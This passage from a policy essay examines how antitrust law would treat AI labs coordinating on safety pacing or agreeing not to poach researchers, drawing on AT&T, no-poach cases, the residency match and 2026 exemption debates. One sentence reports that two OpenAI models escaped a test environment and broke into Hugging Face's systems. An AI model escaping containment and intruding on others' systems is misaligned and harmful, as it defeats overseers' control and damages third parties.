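All of this increase came from outside telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Watzinger and colleagues think this happened because AT&T still controlled the customers. Its local companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made, so a competitor could use Bell's inventions for free but had almost nobody to sell a telephone to. The decree kept AT&T out of other industries, so it could not compete with the firms there that used its patents.

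The government broke up the Bell System in 1984. Telecommunications patents by American inventors then rose by 19%, and companies unconnected with Bell accounted for the growth.

This history also partly supports the case for protected labs. Bell Labs invented the transistor, the solar cell and the laser while its parent company was a monopoly with regulated profits. A company that doesn't fear for its survival can pay for research that may take decades to become useful. However, much of the benefit reached the public because other firms could use the inventions and Bell's scientists could leave.

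Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, directly linked Bell's generous licensing to the departure of important staff. Gordon Teal took his knowledge of transistors to Texas Instruments, and William Shockley started a semiconductor company in California. Moore credited these events with starting the growth of Silicon Valley. A patent describes an invention, but people like Teal also knew how to make it work. If a government opened up the AI labs' inventions but let the labs restrain their researchers, competitors would get the inventions without the people who know how to make them work.

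### Conditions for AI labs

Independent safety testing is an obvious first condition. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, and labs would have to report serious incidents promptly. These rules would cover both parts of accountability, since labs would have to show their evidence and could lose a release if it was poor. Amodei runs one of the labs the rules would bind, and he would benefit if the cost kept out newcomers. However, the threshold would exempt companies that train only small models.

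The AT&T case suggests a further condition, on access. A new AI company may depend on an incumbent for cloud computing, customers or the AI models that help with its research. Vipra and Korinek suggest rules against discrimination, which would bar a lab from refusing to serve a business because it is a competitor. Some models are too dangerous to sell to everyone, so an independent body would have to decide when a refusal was justified.

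Free licensing would be harder to apply to AI labs, because much of a lab's advantage lies in unpublished methods, and making it publish them could help reckless developers as well as careful ones. A government could instead require labs to share their methods for testing models and preventing accidents. This would help newcomers less than the free licensing of AT&T's patents did, but it would make careful work cheaper for everyone.

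A government that allowed a hiring restraint could exempt moves to regulators, universities and independent evaluators, so that expertise could still reach the people who supervise the labs. It could also make the restraint expire after two years unless the labs showed that it had improved safety. Without an end date, the public would have to prove that the restraint was harmful, using evidence held mostly by the labs.

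Changes inside the companies could help too. Amodei wants AI companies to separate power more than most private firms do. One model he offers is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. But OpenAI's board also had formal power over the company in 2023, and its dismissal of Altman did not last. An internal body is a weak substitute for outside supervision if staff and investors can overrule it in a crisis.

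Governments could also own part of the labs. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which forms of ownership would spread AI's economic gains and which would strengthen public oversight. Shares without votes would bring in money but no control. Voting shares or a seat on the board would let officials demand reasons, but a government that profits from a lab may hesitate to delay its products. As a last resort, Vipra and Korinek would break up the companies, for example by separating AI development from cloud computing.

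Governments would need to settle these conditions before granting any protection. By the time of the 1956 decree, the military already depended on AT&T, which limited what the government was willing to demand. Frontier labs also have military contracts, and a few more years of protection would strengthen their position. A secret pact would come with no conditions, so governments can impose them in advance only if labs have to ask permission.

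## Antitrust law and the labs' request for an exemption

American labs that wanted a hiring pact would need permission from Congress, because such an agreement is illegal and can be a crime. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety and the pace of AI development. His proposal did not include hiring, but an exemption for one purpose can affect another. In 2004 Congress exempted the system that assigns young doctors to hospitals, which ended a lawsuit over their pay.

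### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, so once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement existed, the court will not consider the reasons for it.

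The government treats no-poach agreements as illegal per se. Two labs that agree not to hire each other's researchers divide up workers much as two bakeries would divide up customers by agreeing to sell in separate areas, which would leave customers unable to choose between them.

The Justice Department announced in 2016 that it would prosecute such agreements as crimes. In January 2025 the department and the FTC repeated the warning in their *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers*, which also cover unwritten agreements and the exchange of information about pay, even through a consultant or software. A person convicted under Section 1 can go to prison for up to ten years, and a company can be fined up to $100 million, or sometimes more. The guidelines do not bind judges. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against issuing them, objecting that the outgoing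 administration had only days left in office.

The main exception is for ancillary restraints, which are limits that a genuine joint project reasonably needs. A federal appeals court applied this exception in *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* in 2021. AMN supplied travelling nurses to hospitals and used Aya as a subcontractor when it could not fill every post itself. Aya had promised not to recruit AMN's staff. The court found that AMN could not safely have worked with Aya without this promise, so it applied the rule of reason. Aya lost because it had not shown that the promise harmed competition.

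Labs could use this exception for some joint work on safety. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic jointly evaluated models they had already released. If two labs each assigned five researchers to a similar project for three months and promised not to recruit those ten people until six months after it ended, a court would probably accept the promise, but it would not accept one covering thousands of employees who had nothing to do with the project. The Justice Department made this objection to the Silicon Valley agreements in 2010, noting that they were not limited by job, product or time.

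### Prosecutions and lawsuits

Prosecutors have found it hard to win criminal cases over hiring agreements. In 2022 they tried DaVita, which runs dialysis clinics, and its former chief executive over alleged agreements with three other companies not to solicit staff. The judge told the jury that the defendants were guilty only if they had meant to end meaningful competition for those employees. The jury acquitted them. A year later, another judge threw out a case against six people in the aerospace industry before it reached the jury, because the alleged agreement had so many exceptions that engineers kept moving between the companies.

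Some prosecutions have succeeded. A nurse-staffing company in Nevada pleaded guilty in 2022 to agreeing with a competitor not to hire each other's nurses or raise their pay, and paid $134,000 in fines and restitution. In April 2025 a jury convicted a Las Vegas executive of fixing nurses' pay, the first such verdict in a labour-market case. Juries may find it easier to see fixing wages as price-fixing than to see a promise not to recruit that way.

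A leaky pact among labs might therefore escape criminal punishment, but the labs could still face civil suits, where the standard of proof is lower and successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If a pact cost 1,000 researchers 5% of an average salary of $4 million, they would lose $200 million a year and could claim $600 million. Few would collect that much. The Silicon Valley companies settled for about 14% of the losses that the employees' expert had estimated, before tripling. A lab that expected to settle on those terms might still make money from a pact, so the threat of prison could deter its executives more than damages would.

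### Delivery Hero and Glovo

Europe also treats no-poach agreements as cartels. In June 2025 the European Commission fined two food-delivery companies, Delivery Hero and Glovo, €329 million in its first decision against a labour-market cartel. The fine also punished the companies for sharing sensitive information and dividing national markets between them.

The agreement began after Delivery Hero bought a minority stake in Glovo in 2018. The shareholders' contract barred each company from hiring certain employees of the other, and the two later extended this to a general understanding not to approach each other's staff. It lasted until Delivery Hero took full control in 2022.

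AI companies have similar financial ties. Google, for example, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic while competing with it. An investor may have good reason to protect a few key people during a deal, but that could not have justified Delivery Hero's general ban. The Commission's decision also matters to American labs because many employ researchers in Europe.

### Could safety excuse a pact?

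Labs might admit that a pact limits competition but argue that competition makes AI dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, and that people might die as a result.

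The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act, and that courts could not make exceptions for dangerous products. It therefore did not examine whether the engineers' claim was true. Engineers who thought competition was bad for their industry would have to ask Congress to change the law. The argument for a hiring pact is that competition leads labs to rush tests, just as the engineers argued that it would lead to weak bridges.

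*NCAA v. Alston* (2021) involved a restraint closer to those on hiring. American universities had agreed through the NCAA, the body that runs college sport, to limit what each could give its athletes. The Court unanimously upheld an order that lifted the limits on education-related benefits, such as scholarships for graduate school and paid internships. It applied the rule of reason because teams need some common rules to compete. The NCAA asked for more lenient review because it also served educational aims, but the Court refused and again directed such arguments to Congress.

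The decision left some joint limits on athletes' pay in place. The lower court had allowed limits on pay unrelated to education, and the athletes did not ask the Supreme Court to overturn that part of the ruling. But labs would be in a weaker position than the NCAA, because they can build and sell models without common rules on hiring.

Courts could also reject any argument by the labs that the public's gain outweighed researchers' loss. In *Deslandes v. McDonald's* (2023), a federal appeals court revived a suit by workers whose restaurants had promised not to hire from one another. The judges said that benefits to customers could not justify holding down workers' pay.

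How courts would rule is somewhat uncertain because none has yet considered an industry that might cause a catastrophe. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks judges might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins when a model fails a safety test, since most of the people at risk have no dealings with the labs. He doubts that this would reassure a lab's lawyers, who would have to expect years of litigation. A hiring pact would be even harder to defend because, unlike a pause, it would not stop the dangerous work itself. It would reduce danger only if it kept the field small and a smaller field then raced less. A judge could reasonably ask why the labs had not agreed to a pause instead.

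### How the labs came to ask for a waiver

The labs' public campaign first focused on the pace of research. In June 2026 Anthropic's policy institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process of AI systems designing their own successors. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

On 28 July employees of several labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had hired from OpenAI a year earlier. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

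The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for a slowdown, such as ways to check that every company was complying. They did not ask any lab to slow down. A policy specialist who had spoken to many signatories told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but did not want a pause itself.

Amodei went further on Saturday 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs now had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), his plan included outside evaluators with offices and laptops inside each lab, common safety standards, and limits on the rate of progress. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

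The other leaders replied within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12.30 that labs needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know they had only wanted regulatory capture or influence over the election.

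Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the labs or at least make their talks possible. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", the Associated Press reported. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

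Senators had already sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The proposal attracted little attention before the September debate.

### The response in Washington

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who often criticises technology companies, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful firms from antitrust law. He expected them to collude and stifle competition.

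Ferguson responded on 15 September without naming Anthropic, and said he spoke only for himself. When companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, he said, "all of my alarm bells go off". He accused them of seeking barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

His suspicion fits the economics of raising rivals' costs, but it applies better to some requests than to others. Letting labs tell each other about a dangerous test result would not raise a newcomer's costs, but letting them set a common limit on research could freeze the current ranking. Ferguson serves an administration that wants American labs to move fast, so he also had a political reason to oppose a slowdown.

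In October the administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat, in business slang, is whatever keeps competitors out. Law360 described the exemption companies had sought from Congress and regulators as broad, while Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one. A broad exemption is much more likely to cover subjects such as hiring.

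Trump preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September he signed an accord with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google and Nvidia. Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding". They mention no hiring limit or antitrust waiver.

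OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before. A lab needs no waiver to make a decision like that alone. Likewise, Anthropic could lawfully decide by itself to stop hiring from OpenAI, but it would break the law if it did so in return for a promise from OpenAI.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products, and that this makes subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini worth less than they would be under free competition. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and seek triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement. The suit does not concern researchers' pay or job moves.

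The plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' own statements, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and the replies were the acceptance. They also argue that his request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

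The plaintiffs must show an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behavior by competitors is not enough. "Dario is right" expresses an opinion, and Musk did not promise to do anything. Lehane's confirmation of several weeks of joint work is better evidence, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing on a pace. The plaintiffs must also connect the alleged agreement to a loss, and it would be difficult to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without it.

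Companies generally have a right to ask the government to change the law, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to the labs' asking for an exemption. But using that request as evidence against the labs in court could give labs a reason to coordinate quietly instead of asking.

No ruling in the case is publicly known as of early December 2026. Courts often take months to decide whether an antitrust complaint can go forward, and longer to reach a trial. Meanwhile, the suit gives lawyers at every lab a reason to be careful about what their executives say to one another. An executive who publicly proposed a truce on hiring would run a similar risk, because the FTC can pursue an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it.

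### How an exemption for pacing could reach hiring

Suppose the labs receive permission to limit research, and each agrees to spend no more than 30% of its computing power on making models more capable. Lab B then hires 20 of Lab A's best researchers and makes much more progress with its 30%. Lab A could complain that Lab B had evaded the limit, and the labs might agree not to hire from each other while the limit lasted. If the exemption covered everything "reasonably necessary" to slow AI development, they could plausibly argue that it covered the no-hire agreement too.

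Courts usually read antitrust exemptions narrowly, so the argument might fail. The labs could also avoid the problem by limiting what models can do instead of how much computing power goes into research. A team that moved to Lab B would then help that lab reach the limit sooner but not exceed it.

Inspections could also help labs match each other's pay offers. To prove that they had slowed down, labs might show each other how many people worked on each project and what those projects cost, and they could use these figures to work out what their rivals paid. An independent auditor could check the figures without passing them on to rival labs, much as the auditors in the White House accord are supposed to report to each company's own board.

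Baseball's antitrust exemption was won against a new competitor and then protected a hiring pact, the reserve clause, for decades. In 1922 the Supreme Court held that professional baseball was not interstate commerce and so fell outside the Sherman Act. A club from a failed rival league had sued, complaining that the established leagues had shut it out. In 1953 and 1972 the Court relied on that decision to reject players' suits against the reserve clause. By then the justices thought the original reasoning was out of date, but they left the matter to Congress, which did not give major league players the protection of antitrust law until 1998.

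### The residency match

The law on medical residents is a closer comparison because Congress wrote it deliberately and tried to exclude pay from the exemption. Doctors in the United States train in hospitals for several years after medical school. Applicants and training programmes rank each other, and a computer assigns each applicant to at most one programme. Both sides promise in advance to accept the result, so an applicant cannot use an offer from one hospital to get more money from another.

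In 2002 Paul Jung and two other doctors sued the National Resident Matching Program, which runs the match, along with the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) and many hospitals. In *Jung v. AAMC*, they alleged that the match and the sharing of salary data kept residents' pay low. A judge allowed the main claim to proceed in February 2004. Two months later Congress exempted the match from antitrust law through a pension law, the Pension Funding Equity Act.

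The exemption makes it lawful to run or take part in a match, and states that hospitals still may not agree to fix residents' pay. But another provision bars courts from admitting evidence of participation in a match to support an antitrust claim, which deprives residents of much of the evidence they would need to prove that hospitals had fixed pay. The doctors' claim about pay depended on the match, so the judge dismissed their case that August, and an appeals court agreed in 2006.

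Economists disagree about whether the match itself lowers pay. Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin's *Matching and Price Competition* (2006) models hospitals that set a salary for each post before they know who will fill it. Because the hospitals do not bid for a particular doctor, pay is lower and more equal than in an open market. But in 2003 Muriel Niederle and Alvin Roth compared fellowships, a later stage of training, and found no significant difference in pay between specialties that used a match and those that did not.

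Nikhil Agarwal's *An Empirical Model of the Medical Match* (2015) offers another explanation for low pay. Good training places are scarce, and young doctors will accept less money to get one. He estimated that in family medicine this kept salaries at least $23,000 a year below what residents were worth to their hospitals, and that ending the match would not remove the gap.

None of these studies measures the effect of the 2004 exemption. Hospitals had used the match since the 1950s and carried on as before, so there is no clear change to study. The exemption may have had little effect on pay if the match was harmless, or it may have allowed the match to keep pay down when the lawsuit would have ended that. In 2025 a committee of the House of Representatives held a hearing on whether to keep the exemption.

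The main lesson for AI labs is that excluding pay-fixing from an exemption will not protect researchers if another provision keeps the evidence out of court. Congress put the residents' exemption in a pension law, where few people who cared about residents' pay would have looked for it. An exemption for AI labs could go unnoticed in the same way if it were put in the annual defence bill, which few AI researchers read.

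### Working within existing law

Congress could decide that the labs need no exemption. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust*, a survey of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the agencies could lawfully trade competition for safety after *Professional Engineers*. The Chamber gives no names or numbers, so the survey is a rough guide to opinion.

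Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They want rules for how labs conduct safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Altman's statement that OpenAI could start without an exemption gives their suspicion some support. But he was talking about safety work in general, and a lab can do much of that without agreeing on a pace with its competitors.

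The Justice Department could give labs more certainty through a business review letter, which tells a company whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. The department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and are considering new ones. Ferguson opposed the withdrawal, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption. However, neither a letter nor guidelines would stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. The four subscribers in *Buist* could have sued even if the Justice Department had approved the labs' talks.

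Existing law protects researchers best because a general no-poach agreement stays illegal, but it does the least for labs that sincerely want to slow down together. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, are the ones a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

### A narrow exemption

Felstead opposes a general exemption but would accept a narrow one. In his March article he suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which encourages joint research. Under that act, courts judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. The act does not protect agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to extend it to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger. Felstead wants these pauses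 to be transparent, temporary and open to review.

If hiring limits counted as part of a protected project, the researchers in the example who lost $200 million in pay could claim $200 million instead of $600 million, and they would first have to win under the rule of reason. The amendment would therefore need to exclude hiring and pay explicitly.

Felstead's other model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The act does not protect price-fixing or the division of markets. Congress could use similar wording for AI and add that labs may not limit hiring, fix pay or exchange salary data. It should also let researchers use evidence from the labs' safety talks in court, so that they do not end up in Jung's position. Labs might then speak less freely in those talks, but they could reduce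 the risk by keeping recruiters and pay managers out of them.

A narrow exemption would permit cooperation without requiring it. A reckless lab could stay out, and the careful ones might then decide that slowing down was too risky.

### A legal duty on every lab

Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution. If a statute required every frontier developer to stop when a model crossed a certain threshold, the labs would not need to agree on anything, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. They would also have less excuse for a hiring pact, because no lab could claim that it needed one to hold another to a bargain.

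In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) reports that they include a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the limit to itself. Former FTC chair Lina Khan also wants Congress to act. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she compares AI to railways, medicines and nuclear power, which governments regulated because they were dangerous as well as useful.

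A legal duty on every lab would bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement, but it could also keep out newcomers if compliance were expensive. Congress could reduce that risk by applying the duty only to very capable models and paying for some of the tests. It would be harder to stop the leading labs from shaping the thresholds in their own favour, so a legal duty would not fully address Ferguson's warning. An American law also would not bind Chinese labs, and Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

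Of the three approaches, a legal duty would do the most to slow the race and give labs the least reason to limit hiring, but it is also the hardest to obtain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto a bill, and in September he promised never to "stifle" AI. Until that changes, clearer guidance from the agencies is probably the most that labs can expect. Such guidance could help them share safety research without making it easier for them to stop researchers from leaving.
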